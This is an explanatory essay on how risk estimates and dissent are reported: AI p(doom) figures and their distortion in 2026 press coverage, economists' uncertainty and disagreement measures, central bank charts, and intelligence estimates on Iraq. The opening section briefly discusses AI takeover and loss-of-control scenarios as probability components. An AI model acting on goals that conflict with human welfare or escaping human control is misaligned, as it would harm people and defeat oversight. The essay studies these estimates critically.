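Lists also supply figures for research. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, breaks the probability of doom into four steps. The first, p1, is the probability that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. The second, p2, is the probability that it then takes over the important decisions. The third, p3, is the probability that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. The fourth, p4, is the probability that an AI which starts with good goals can't correct them when they later turn out to be wrong. Doom can come about through a conflict at the start or through a later failure:

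p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the four steps' probabilities. They took nine p(doom) figures from PauseAI's page and chose probabilities for the steps that reproduce each figure. For Bengio's 20%, they set all four to 50%, which gives 0.125 + 0.0625, or about 19%. For Amodei's 10–25%, they set the arrival of transformative AI to 100% and the other three steps to 30%, 30% and 50%, which gives 0.09 + 0.105, or about 20%.

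The two scenarios have nearly the same total. In the first, AI is as likely as not to fall short of transforming the economy, while in the second it certainly transforms it and the main hope is that people stay in charge. Countless other combinations of the four probabilities would also fit the known total. Growiec and Prettner point this out and warn readers not to attribute the values to the people named. But readers could easily make that mistake when Bengio's name appears at the end of a row of four probabilities, particularly since he has described some of his reasoning. He told an interviewer that he saw a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale.

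Treating the nine figures as estimates of one quantity is less defensible. The paper's p(doom) covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, but its 0.38% for superforecasters covers only extinction by 2100, and Amodei's figure is for things going really badly, which is vague. The paper gives LeCun's figure as 0% in the text and below 0.01% in the table. The table lists 50% for Hinton, although he also gives 10–20%. The paper quotes Legg's 5–50% in the present tense, about fifteen years after he gave it. It also describes Ord's one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100, the same mistake Alexander made when writing about the 2022 tournament.

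These problems barely weaken the paper's main conclusion, that even a small probability of catastrophe would justify large spending on AI safety. The conclusion doesn't depend on which of the nine figures is right, a question the paper leaves open. The problems would matter much more in a study that averaged the figures or used their spread to measure expert disagreement.

### One estimate in September 2026

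On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that his post drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied a few hours after the post. Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* quotes his reply at length.

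Hubinger agreed with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He continued, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He presented the general belief as shared but the number as his own. The word "it" is slightly ambiguous, because the number could be the chance that AI is able to kill everyone or the chance that it will, which is a stronger claim. He almost certainly meant the chance that it will, and most of the press took it that way.

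Several outlets changed Hubinger's estimate when they repeated it. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) left out "more than", which turned a lower limit into a point estimate. The article's summary also added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. This condition could make the overall risk much lower. If there were an even chance of proper safeguards, and these removed the danger completely, a 10% risk without them would be a 5% risk overall.

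The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gives its time frame as "this decade". The article itself correctly attributes the estimate to one researcher and gives the time frame as the next ten years. Little more than four years of this decade remain, so the summary assigns the same probability to less than half the time. A hurried reader might see only the summary. The error probably came from combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's date.

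The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attributes Hubinger's number to Coxon, although the text below it attributes the number correctly. Briefly's *Shut It Down* (2026) called Hubinger a former employee of Anthropic, apparently confusing him with Coxon. Hubinger's statement was remarkable because he made it while still a senior employee there, and the error hides this.

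The Financial Express article *'AI could kill all humans'* was more careful. It explained that the figure was Hubinger's personal view and that Anthropic had not assigned a 10% probability to extinction. It also reported his later clarification that the risk from current models is low. Gaydio, a British radio station, reported the clarification too, and said that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, had cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for a new multinational treaty on AI.

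Other articles put Hubinger's figure beside numbers that measure something else. Axios cited Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction, a "risk" of up to 20% from Elon Musk and Amodei's 25% as evidence that leading figures had echoed Hubinger's position for years. None of the three, as Axios reports them, has a ten-year limit. Scribner's article illustrated the question of how AI could kill us all with a chart from the MIT Delphi study. That study's definition of a catastrophe includes events far less severe than extinction, so readers who take the chart as an answer to the headline will be misled.

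Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, cites Christiano's statement that he sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Loss of control can lead to extinction, and Christiano has said that most people could die if it happens, but loss of control and extinction are different outcomes, and he gave no probability for either in that statement.

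In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), a software engineer, objects to giving a number at all. Gold argues that when people outside the field hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic, they assume it is an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Axios similarly noted that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while most people hear it as a safety warning, like an aircraft maker announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

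Gold is right about how people hear the figure, but dropping the number would not have made the message less frightening or more accurate. Coxon's post had no number and frightened far more people. Because Hubinger gave a number, a date and an outcome, readers could compare his forecast with others and see where the newspapers had altered his words. A range and an explanation of what the figure was based on would also have helped. Whether any such number should guide policy is a separate question.

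Hubinger looks extremely worried compared with LEAP's median expert, but 24 of the 39 people in the encyclopedia have higher figures than his, if "more than 10%" means something close to 10%.

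## Disagreement and uncertainty in surveys of economic forecasters

In 1968 two American organisations began a quarterly survey that asked professional economists for their best guess about inflation and the probability of each range of values it might take. Economists call such a list of probabilities a density forecast, and it shows directly how unsure each person is. Most economic surveys don't collect density forecasts, and economists have argued for decades over whether the spread of best guesses can measure that uncertainty instead.

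### What the forecasters fill in

The American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research ran the survey until 1990, when the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia took it over and renamed it the Survey of Professional Forecasters. About 60 people answered at the start, as few as 14 in 1990, and around 30 per quarter later that decade. The European Central Bank has run a similar survey since 1999, covering inflation, growth and unemployment in the euro area. *Surveys of Professionals*, a handbook chapter by Clements, Rich and Tracy (2022), focuses on these two surveys. The Bank of England has asked outside forecasters for probabilities since 1996.

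A respondent might put a 20% chance on inflation of 2–3%, 60% on 3–4% and 20% on 4–5%. If an analyst places each probability at the middle of its range, the mean is 3.5% and the variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.4. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.63 percentage points. If the analyst instead spreads each probability evenly across its range, the mean stays the same but the standard deviation rises to 0.70. The survey organisers average the probabilities for each range across all respondents and publish the result as a pooled distribution.

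The choice of ranges can distort the results. From 1981 to 1991 the US survey offered only six ranges, and in early 1985 about 60% of the pooled probability fell into the lowest, "below 4%", which made it nearly impossible to tell how wide the distribution was. In May 2003 the Bank of England merged its two highest ranges for economic growth, 3–4% and more than 4%, into "more than 3%". An analyst who treated the new range as no wider than the others would have wrongly concluded that uncertainty had fallen.

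### Why economists used the spread

In the 1970s, many economists thought that high and unstable inflation harmed the economy by making the future harder to predict, which would lead firms to sign shorter contracts and misread price changes. To test this, they needed a measure of how uncertain people had been in the past. The longest-running source was a survey by the newspaper columnist Joseph Livingston, who asked economists twice a year for point forecasts (single figures). Researchers took the standard deviation of these forecasts and called it inflation uncertainty.

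Levi and Makin (1980) found that employment grew more slowly when forecasts were further apart. Some studies found that interest rates were lower when the spread was wider, and others found that they were higher. Bomberger and Frazer (1981) defended using the spread as a measure of uncertainty by showing that it closely followed the size of recent forecasting errors.

In *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction* (1992, a reprint of their 1987 article), Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros objected that past errors are only one source of uncertainty. Forecasters may also be unsure because the latest data conflict or because they expect a policy change. They used density forecasts from the US survey, which Zarnowitz had helped to found, to check whether disagreement and individual uncertainty move together.

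### The variance decomposition

The pooled distribution contains both disagreement and individual uncertainty, and some algebra separates them. Suppose there are several forecasters, and each has a distribution with its own mean and variance. In any distribution, the average of the squared values equals the variance plus the square of the mean. The average squared value in the pool is therefore the average, across forecasters, of each one's variance plus their squared mean. Subtracting the square of the pooled mean gives the pooled variance:

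pooled variance = average individual variance + variance of the individual means

Suppose one forecaster expects inflation of 2% and another expects 4%, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 points (a variance of 0.25). The pooled mean is 3%. The expected squared values are 4 + 0.25 for the first forecaster and 16 + 0.25 for the second, which average 10.25. Subtracting the squared pooled mean, 9, gives a pooled variance of 1.25. Of this, 0.25 is individual uncertainty and 1 is disagreement, since each forecaster's mean is one point from the pooled mean.

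If two people both expect 3%, each with a standard deviation of about 1.12 points, their pooled variance is also 1.25. The table models every forecaster's distribution as a bell curve.

| Panel | Average individual variance | Disagreement | Pooled variance | Chance of inflation between 2.5% and 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 2%, one at 4%, each fairly sure | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 | 16% |
| Both at 3%, each much less sure | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 35% |

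The first pool has two peaks, with little probability between them, and the second has one. A reader who knew only the mean and variance could not tell the two pools apart.

The sum works for variances but not for standard deviations. In the first panel, the standard deviations are 0.5 for individual uncertainty, 1 for disagreement and 1.12 for the pool. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2008) remark in *Uncertainty and Disagreement in Economic Prediction* that Zarnowitz and Lambros worked with standard deviations throughout and seem not to have noticed the decomposition.

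### Does disagreement track uncertainty?

Zarnowitz and Lambros studied the US surveys from 1969 to 1981, concentrating on the 80 people who had taken part at least 12 times. They matched each person's point forecast with the same person's probabilities. For inflation, individuals' probability distributions had an average standard deviation of 0.84 points, while the standard deviation of the point forecasts was only 0.54. The spread of the point forecasts also varied much more from year to year. Anyone using that spread to measure uncertainty would have thought forecasters more confident than they were, and would have seen large changes in confidence that had not occurred.

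Disagreement and individual uncertainty tended to rise together, but weakly. When the spread of point forecasts widened by one point, the average individual standard deviation rose by only about 0.2 points. Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that forecasters may bunch together when they are most unsure, because nobody wants to be wrong with an unusual forecast. Individual uncertainty about inflation clearly rose when forecasters expected more inflation, as theorists had supposed, but the spread of point forecasts hardly showed this.

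Giordani and Söderlind (2000), in *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty*, reached a more favourable conclusion from the same survey, using the first quarter of each year from 1969 to 1999. They found that disagreement had a correlation of 0.85 with the standard deviation of the pooled distribution and 0.46 with the typical individual's standard deviation. (A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.) The published version, Giordani and Söderlind (2003), uses data up to 2001 and also concludes that disagreement is a better proxy for uncertainty than earlier work had indicated.

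The higher figure arises partly because disagreement is one of the two parts of the pooled variance. Their conclusion therefore depends on whether the pooled distribution is the right measure of uncertainty. Boero and colleagues prefer the average individual variance because disagreement does not affect it. Paolo Giordani and Paul Söderlind defend the pooled distribution with the example of a patient whose two doctors give different diagnoses. Even if each doctor is certain, the patient has reason to be unsure.

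But their own model of forecasting implies the opposite. Suppose forecasters have different information, use it correctly and judge their own uncertainty accurately. Averaging their forecasts then cancels some of their errors, and the error variance of the average is the individual variance *minus* disagreement. If the individual variance is 0.8 and disagreement is 0.3, the average forecast has an error variance of 0.5, but the pooled distribution has a variance of 1.1. In such a panel, disagreement reflects differences in what people know, and pooling their probabilities makes the future look less predictable than it is.

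This can't describe a large panel split evenly between forecasts of 2% and 4% whose members each have a standard deviation of 0.5. Subtracting the variance across forecasts (1) from each member's own variance (0.25) would give a negative variance, which is impossible, so these forecasters must be too sure of themselves. Giordani and Söderlind checked whether real forecasters were too sure of themselves by counting how often actual inflation fell within the range that each measure implied.

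| Intended share of years within the range | Range from the pooled distribution | Range from the typical individual |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 84% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |
| 80% | 84% | 68% |
| 66% | 58% | 35% |

The pooled distribution did much better, which suggests that individual forecasters underestimated their uncertainty and that disagreement made up for some of this. The test covers only about thirty years, so the gap in the second row amounts to three years. Giordani and Söderlind accept that the gap could be due to the small sample. If it is not, the pooled distribution is useful because it corrects for overconfidence, and a panel of better-calibrated forecasters would not need it.

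They also argue that the pooled distribution matters for asset prices, regardless of how good a forecast it is. Under a common assumption about attitudes to risk, the price of an asset that pays out only if inflation is high depends on the average probability investors give to high inflation, weighted towards those who consume more. If all investors consume the same amount, the price will be the same whether they all give high inflation a 50% chance or half are certain of it and half rule it out.

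### Why the answer changes with the period

The Bank of England's survey gave a different result again, with practically no relation between disagreement and average individual uncertainty in forecasts nine quarters ahead. Boero and colleagues analysed 39 rounds from May 1996 to November 2005, with 23 to 38 forecasters in each, and found correlations of 0.03 for inflation and −0.11 for growth.

For shorter inflation forecasts, the correlations over the whole period were 0.63 for the current year and 0.86 for the following one. These high values come almost entirely from the first three years. The government gave the Bank the power to set interest rates in May 1997, and over the next two years forecasters became both more confident about inflation and less divided over it. From spring 1999 onwards, the correlations were 0.02 and −0.08. Boero and colleagues note that earlier US studies, which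 found more support for using the spread, included the much more turbulent years after 1968, and that US work with newer data found less support. One of the newer studies they cite is by Robert Rich and Joseph Tracy, who published the final version in 2010.

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng gave a more formal explanation in the same year. They divided each forecaster's error into two parts. One part comes from the forecaster's own information or method. The other comes from later events that nobody foresaw, such as a jump in the price of oil, and is the same for everyone. Only the individual part can make forecasts differ, so a forecaster's total uncertainty is roughly the disagreement plus the variance of the shared part.

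Suppose disagreement has a variance of 0.2 and shared shocks have a variance of 0.3, so total uncertainty is 0.5. A war then breaks out near an important shipping route, and every forecaster sees that energy prices could rise or fall. The variance of the shared shocks rises to 1.3, and total uncertainty triples to 1.5. If nobody changes their best guess, disagreement remains at 0.2. On this account, disagreement tracks changes in uncertainty well only while the variance of shared shocks stays about the same.

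This is compatible with Boero and colleagues' finding of no relation between disagreement and uncertainty in a calm decade. Neither quantity changes much in such a decade, so most of the movement in both is noise, and the noise in one does not match the noise in the other. In a turbulent period, the correlation can be high if a crisis, or perhaps a change of monetary regime, raises disagreement and shared risk together, but it will be low if the crisis mostly adds a risk that everybody recognises. The correlation in one period is therefore a poor predictor of the correlation in the next.

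Lahiri and Sheng's account also implies that the spread should be a worse measure of uncertainty for more distant dates, because there is more time for shared shocks. The figures from Zarnowitz and Lambros don't fit this. With about a quarter and a half to go, the spread of inflation forecasts was 0.34 points against an average individual standard deviation of 0.76. With four and a half quarters to go, the two were much closer, at 0.70 and 0.86. The survey form may partly explain this, because its ranges were one point wide. A forecaster who was sure that inflation would be within a few tenths of 5% had to split the probability between the range below 5% and the one above it, and so looked less certain than they were. This distortion is greatest for short-range forecasts, where people are most confident.

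European data offer less support for using the spread of forecasts to measure uncertainty. In *The Measurement and Behavior of Uncertainty*, Abel, Rich and colleagues (2016) studied forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment from the European Central Bank's survey. They found that individual uncertainty had risen at every forecast horizon since 2007, and that neither the spread of forecasts nor their accuracy was a reliable proxy for it. An earlier version by Rich, Song and Tracy described the relation between uncertainty and the spread as very weak.

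Rich and Tracy (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement*, followed individual respondents in the European survey and found an economically insignificant relation between disagreement and uncertainty, even when economic volatility changed. That counts against the idea that volatility alone determines whether the spread of forecasts tracks uncertainty. However, their data begin in 1999, so they include nothing like the inflation of the 1970s, and the paper was finished before prices surged in 2021 and 2022. The data in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* run to the third quarter of 2026, so the surge can be examined with the same decomposition.

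### Forecasters who come and go

Rich and Tracy also found that uncertainty differs mainly from one respondent to another, while disagreement varies mainly from one period to another. Some respondents consistently give wide distributions and others narrow ones. Boero, Smith and Wallis (2015), in *The Measurement and Characteristics of Professional Forecasters' Uncertainty*, had found the same persistence in the Bank of England's survey and compared it to some forecasters' habitual optimism or pessimism. In the Bank's November 2005 survey, a few of the 21 respondents put all their probability for inflation two years ahead into two ranges, each half a percentage point wide, while others spread theirs over every range on the form.

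Because of these habits, average uncertainty can change when the panel's membership changes. Suppose 30 forecasters each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and ten of them are replaced by people with a standard deviation of 0.9. The average variance rises from 0.25 to about 0.44, and the corresponding standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.66. Measured uncertainty rises by about a third, although no individual forecaster has become less certain. The spread of the point forecasts need not change, so a link between the two measures could disappear for reasons unrelated to the economy. Turnover could also create a link, if the new members are both less certain and more unconventional than those they replace.

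Forecasters joining and leaving the survey can hardly explain the weak relation Zarnowitz and Lambros found between disagreement and uncertainty, because the averages for their 80 regular respondents were almost identical to those for all 192 people who had ever answered. This turnover is a greater concern when a panel is small. In 1990, the US survey was so small that losing five people would have removed a third of it.

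Analysts must also choose which answers to keep. Zarnowitz and Lambros removed 116 distributions in which the respondent had put 100% on a single range. This is a sensible way to treat answers that may be careless, but some of these respondents may really have been that confident, and removing their answers makes the group look slightly less sure.

Some of the spread between point forecasts may also arise because forecasters mean different things by their best guess. In the Bank of England's survey, point forecasts of growth nine quarters ahead were more than 0.2 percentage points above the mean of the same forecaster's probability distribution in 47% of cases, and more than 0.2 points below it in only 5%. Many forecasters apparently reported a favourable scenario instead of an average of what might happen. A point forecast could also differ from the mean if the forecaster reported the single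 most likely outcome, or thought it worse to be wrong in one direction than the other.

### When uncertainty and disagreement have different effects

Recent work has studied disagreement for its own sake rather than as a proxy. In *Term Structure of Uncertainty*, Binder, McElroy and Sheng measure disagreement and uncertainty separately in the European survey, for horizons of one to five years. In their model, forecasters receive both private and public information. Public information tends to move everyone's forecasts in the same direction, so it can reduce disagreement without reducing uncertainty much.

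Melo Fernandes (2021), in *ECB communication as a stabilization and coordination device*, finds that professional forecasters disagree less about inflation when the European Central Bank releases new information about its economic outlook. The forecasters may have learned something, or those who are unsure may find it safe to move towards the Bank's figure. The spread of forecasts narrows in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether individual forecasters' probability distributions have narrowed too.

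*Agreed and Disagreed Uncertainty* (2023) used surveys of households rather than professional forecasters. It reports that a rise in uncertainty harms economic activity, as the usual theory predicts, when households agree about current and future conditions, but that the effect is benign when they disagree. If this is right, economists who use disagreement as a measure of uncertainty are mixing two things with different effects, which might help explain some of the contradictory results from the 1970s and 1980s.

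The study's index of disagreement responds much more to the shocks it classes as agreed uncertainty than to those it classes as disagreed uncertainty. These labels describe types of shock identified with a statistical model, so "disagreed uncertainty" does not mean the spread of answers in a survey.

### Dots and fans

Central banks also have to decide how much of their own officials' disagreement to publish. The US Federal Reserve and the Bank of England chose very different charts.

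The Federal Reserve introduced its "dot plot" in January 2012. Each participant in its rate-setting meetings, including the regional bank presidents without a current vote, marks the interest rate they think would be appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. The chart shows one dot for each person and year, without names. In June 2024, four of the 19 participants thought the rate should stay unchanged for the rest of the year, seven wanted one quarter-point cut and eight wanted two.

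The median was one cut, although more people wanted two. If two of the seven people who wanted one cut had switched to two, the median would have been two cuts. Readers could see how close this was only if they had the chart as well as the median.

The dots show disagreement but not individual uncertainty. Someone with no idea what the economy will do places the same kind of dot as someone who is certain. The Federal Reserve tries to make up for this elsewhere in the same document by reporting whether participants think uncertainty is higher or lower than usual. Since 2017, it has also drawn bands around the median economic forecasts, with widths based on past forecasting errors.

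The dots also don't show why officials disagree. Two officials can place different dots because they expect different inflation rates, or because they expect the same rate but would respond to it differently. Readers can't tell which, because the dots are unnamed and can't be matched with the same official's inflation forecast.

The Bank of England's fan chart shows the probable range of inflation as coloured bands, darkest near the centre, that widen into the future. It represents a single collective distribution from the nine members of the Monetary Policy Committee, which sets the interest rate. According to Boero and colleagues, the committee usually began with the size of the forecast errors of the previous ten years and then discussed whether current circumstances called for a wider or narrower fan. It widened the fan in February 2003 because of the war in Iraq, and by August judged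 that the exceptional uncertainty had passed. The outside forecasters' distributions did not change in the same way.

Two studies published in 2004 compared the fans with actual inflation up to the end of 2003, and both concluded that the fans had been too wide because the committee had overestimated uncertainty. An advantage of publishing a full distribution is that it can be checked in this way. A set of dots for the appropriate interest rate can't be, because each dot shows what an official thinks should happen.

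A fan chart does not separate disagreement among the committee's members from their individual uncertainty. Boero and colleagues treat its width as the average individual uncertainty of the nine members. They needed some such assumption to compare it with the outside forecasters, but the chart would look the same if the members disagreed and the committee had widened the fan to cover all of their views. The Bank published the members' votes by name, which gave readers some information about disagreement, but a vote shows only which interest rate a member preferred that day, not what inflation he or she expected in two years.

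Inflation in Britain passed 11% in October 2022, far above the Bank of England's forecasts. In 2023 the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, who had chaired the Federal Reserve when it introduced the dot plot, to review its methods. His report of April 2024 recommended that the Bank stop publishing fan charts. He thought they had weak foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and received little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios beside the central forecast, to show what might go wrong and how the committee would respond.

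He did not recommend that the Bank adopt the dots. He left open whether the committee should publish its own forecast of interest rates, as a larger step that it should consider later.

Scenarios give reasons, which fan charts and dot plots do not. A fan chart might show a one in ten chance of inflation above 4%, but not whether energy prices or wages would cause it. However, scenarios do not usually have probabilities, and the Bank could leave out the scenario that worries a particular member most. Replacing the fan chart with scenarios alone would therefore remove the Bank's only published estimate of how likely large errors are.

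The Bank committed to acting on the review. Its May 2025 report included two scenarios, one with weaker demand than expected and one with more persistent inflation. In November 2025, when the committee voted five to four to keep interest rates at 4%, the minutes included a named statement from each member. Readers could now compare the majority's reasons with the minority's, which a dot plot or a shared fan chart would not have shown. But the members explained their votes mainly in words, so it was still hard to tell how sure each of them was.

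## Dissent in United States national intelligence estimates

A national intelligence estimate is a joint judgment by the intelligence agencies of the United States on a question such as whether another country is building nuclear weapons. The agencies write it for the president, senior officials and Congress, and usually keep it secret. An agency that disagrees with the common text can state its view in the estimate under its own name, much as members of the Bank of England's committee now do in their minutes. Agencies have done this since the 1950s, which is long enough to see how readers treat a recorded dissent.

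### How the agencies settle the wording

President Truman began the series of national intelligence estimates, and Ford noted in *Estimative Intelligence* that every later president had kept asking for them. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts, has organised the work since 1979. One of its officers agrees on the questions with whoever asked for the estimate and finds analysts to write a draft. Representatives of the intelligence agencies then go through the draft together, often line by line, and the agency heads meet to approve the final text.

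When the agencies' representatives disagree about a sentence, they can look for wording that everyone will accept, or keep the majority's sentence and let the minority add its own. In the early decades, an agency that added its own view "took a footnote". In September 1961, the agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The head of Air Force intelligence put the number at about 50 in a footnote. The real number was four, so the dissent was further from the truth than the main text.

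From the 1970s onwards, the agencies increasingly put dissents in the main text, where they were harder to miss than in footnotes. By 2002, a dissenting agency could have its own passage headed "alternative view".

### Sherman Kent's words of probability

Some disagreements never reached a footnote because nobody noticed them. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia within the year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. He then asked the members of the board that reviewed the estimates, who had all accepted the phrase, what chance they had in mind. Their figures ran from 20% to 80%, according to a Harvard Business Review article that Collins quotes in *Words of estimative probability*.

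Kent went on to head the office for over 15 years, according to CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Profession of Intelligence Analysis*. *Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) begins with an officer reporting on aerial photographs. He first gives the location of a new airfield and the length of its runway, which anyone can check. He then judges that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. Finally, he notes that the other side could lengthen the runways and that it is "possible" they will. The listener learns almost nothing from the last statement, because nearly anything is possible.

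Kent proposed a fixed probability range for each of a few phrases. American intelligence agencies now use a different scale, set out in a directive explained below.

| Kent's phrase (1964) | Range | Official phrase since 2015 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| – | – | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Probable | 63–87% | Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Chances about even | 40–60% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
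| Probably not | 20–40% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| – | – | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with an 85% chance is "probable" on Kent's scale and "very likely" on the current one. Kent's ranges leave a gap between 12% and 20%, while the current ranges have no gaps between them. Neither scale has a phrase for a one-in-a-thousand chance, so neither would help people who disagree about very small risks.

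Kent's colleagues mostly disliked the idea of giving estimative words fixed meanings. He called its supporters "mathematicians" and its opponents "poets". The poets thought numbers would make guesses look like measurements. A CIA introduction to a later copy of the essay says his efforts "did not prevail". But Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a CIA survey that found general agreement only about "probable" and a few equivalents. The survey found much disagreement about other expressions, which supports Kent's view that the words needed fixed meanings.

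In *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, Kesselman (2008) examined 50 words in the main findings of estimates from the 1950s to the 2000s. The most common by far was "will", which appeared over 700 times. An analyst who writes that something "will" happen expresses no doubt and leaves out the view of any colleague who thinks it only likely.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

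In September 2002, while Congress debated military action against Iraq, members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for an estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The intelligence agencies had never written one on that subject, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later report. They finished the estimate in about three weeks.

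The National Intelligence Council's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002) included among its main findings a majority judgment that Iraq had begun to rebuild its nuclear weapons programme around December 1998, when United Nations inspectors left. According to the estimate, Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but would probably have one within the decade if nobody stopped it. With enough fissile material from abroad, it could make a weapon in several months to a year. Otherwise, it would probably need until 2007 to 2009.

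The majority's case relied heavily on aluminium tubes. In 2001 the agencies had learned that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 of them from Hong Kong, according to *How the White House Embraced Disputed Arms Intelligence*, a New York Times investigation reposted by PeaceLink. The alloy was hard enough for the rotors of gas centrifuges, which spin fast to enrich uranium. Before learning of the plan, the agencies had agreed that Iraq had not resumed its nuclear weapons programme. In the 2002 estimate, they all accepted that about 25,000 centrifuges built from such tubes could enrich enough uranium for roughly two weapons a year, but they disagreed about whether Iraq wanted the tubes for that purpose.

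| Agency | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme? | Were the tubes for centrifuges? |
|---|---|---|
| Most agencies | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | Yes | Probably not |
| State Department's intelligence bureau (INR) | Evidence inadequate | Far more likely for artillery rockets |

INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. But it did not find "a compelling case" for a comprehensive programme, and it refused to predict when Iraq might have a weapon. It relied on the Energy Department's technical experts, who had concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges. It also cited the very large quantities Iraq wanted, how Iraq had tested the tubes, and its unusual lack of secrecy in buying them.

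The Energy Department agreed with the majority about the programme but rejected the majority's best-known evidence, the tubes. A count of agencies' views on the programme would have put the department with the majority and left out its doubts about the tubes, which gave readers a reason to be less sure of the answer. The Air Force's intelligence director also dissented on drones. According to the estimate, they were probably intended to deliver biological weapons, but the director thought their small size suggested reconnaissance.

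The estimate did not give these dissents equal prominence. INR's view of the nuclear programme appeared at the end of the main findings, and Energy's view of the tubes appeared in brackets after the majority's. INR's view that claims of Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious" appeared in an annex on page 84, sixty pages after the claims. The list of confidence levels referred to INR's dissent beside the forecast of a weapon by 2007 to 2009, but not beside the high-confidence judgment that Iraq was continuing its nuclear and other weapons programmes.

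### The public version and the speeches

Days later the government published an unclassified paper, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public one began "Iraq has continued", which presented an opinion as fact. Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, an appendix from a parliamentary inquiry, underlines everything in the classified findings that was missing from the public paper.

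The public paper stated that most intelligence specialists thought the tubes were for centrifuges and that some believed they were probably for conventional weapons. It did not disclose that the dissenters were the government's centrifuge experts and the State Department's intelligence bureau, and it left out the bureau's explanation. The Senate committee later concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

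In a speech in Cincinnati on 7 October 2002, President Bush cited Iraq's attempts to buy the tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme, without mentioning the dispute. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, acknowledged the controversy when he spoke to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. He said that most American experts thought the tubes were for centrifuges, while other experts, and the Iraqis themselves, thought they were for rockets. He did not mention that his own department's intelligence bureau was among the doubters. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* describes officials in general as downplaying the dissents.

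The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no such weapons. In July 2004 the Senate committee published a 511-page report. PBS's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) quotes the report's finding that the estimate's conclusions "either overstated or were not supported by" the underlying reports. Excerpts on OnTheIssues show that the committee agreed with INR's alternative view on the nuclear programme. The committee also concluded that the information available to the agencies indicated the tubes were for conventional rockets.

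Stuart Cohen, the acting chairman of the National Intelligence Council at the time of the estimate, defended it in a statement that ProCon reproduces. He thought the agencies had been "on solid ground" in how they reached their judgments, and pointed out that they had only moderate confidence that Iraq had no nuclear weapon. But they had also judged with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and no agency recorded a dissent from that. Dissent helped on the nuclear question because somebody disagreed for good reasons. On chemical and biological weapons every agency was wrong, so the lack of dissent would have misled any reader who found it reassuring.

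### The rules after Iraq

In December 2004, Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which created the post of director of national intelligence and required the director to ensure that policymakers hear about differences in analytic judgment. The director must also assign someone to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", in which analysts test a conclusion or argue against it. A reviewer then checks whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly and separate evidence from assumptions.

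The director turned these duties into rules in 2007 by issuing Intelligence Community Directive 203, which a later director revised in 2015. The directive requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, consider other explanations, explain why a judgment has changed and use the scale of phrases in the table above.

A dissent shows that particular people have looked at the same evidence and reached a different conclusion. An analyst can also set out an alternative explanation that nobody in any agency believes, which may expose a weak assumption. The 2002 estimate already contained dissents, but setting out the case for rockets fully beside the case for centrifuges might have changed the majority's conclusion, or at least its confidence.

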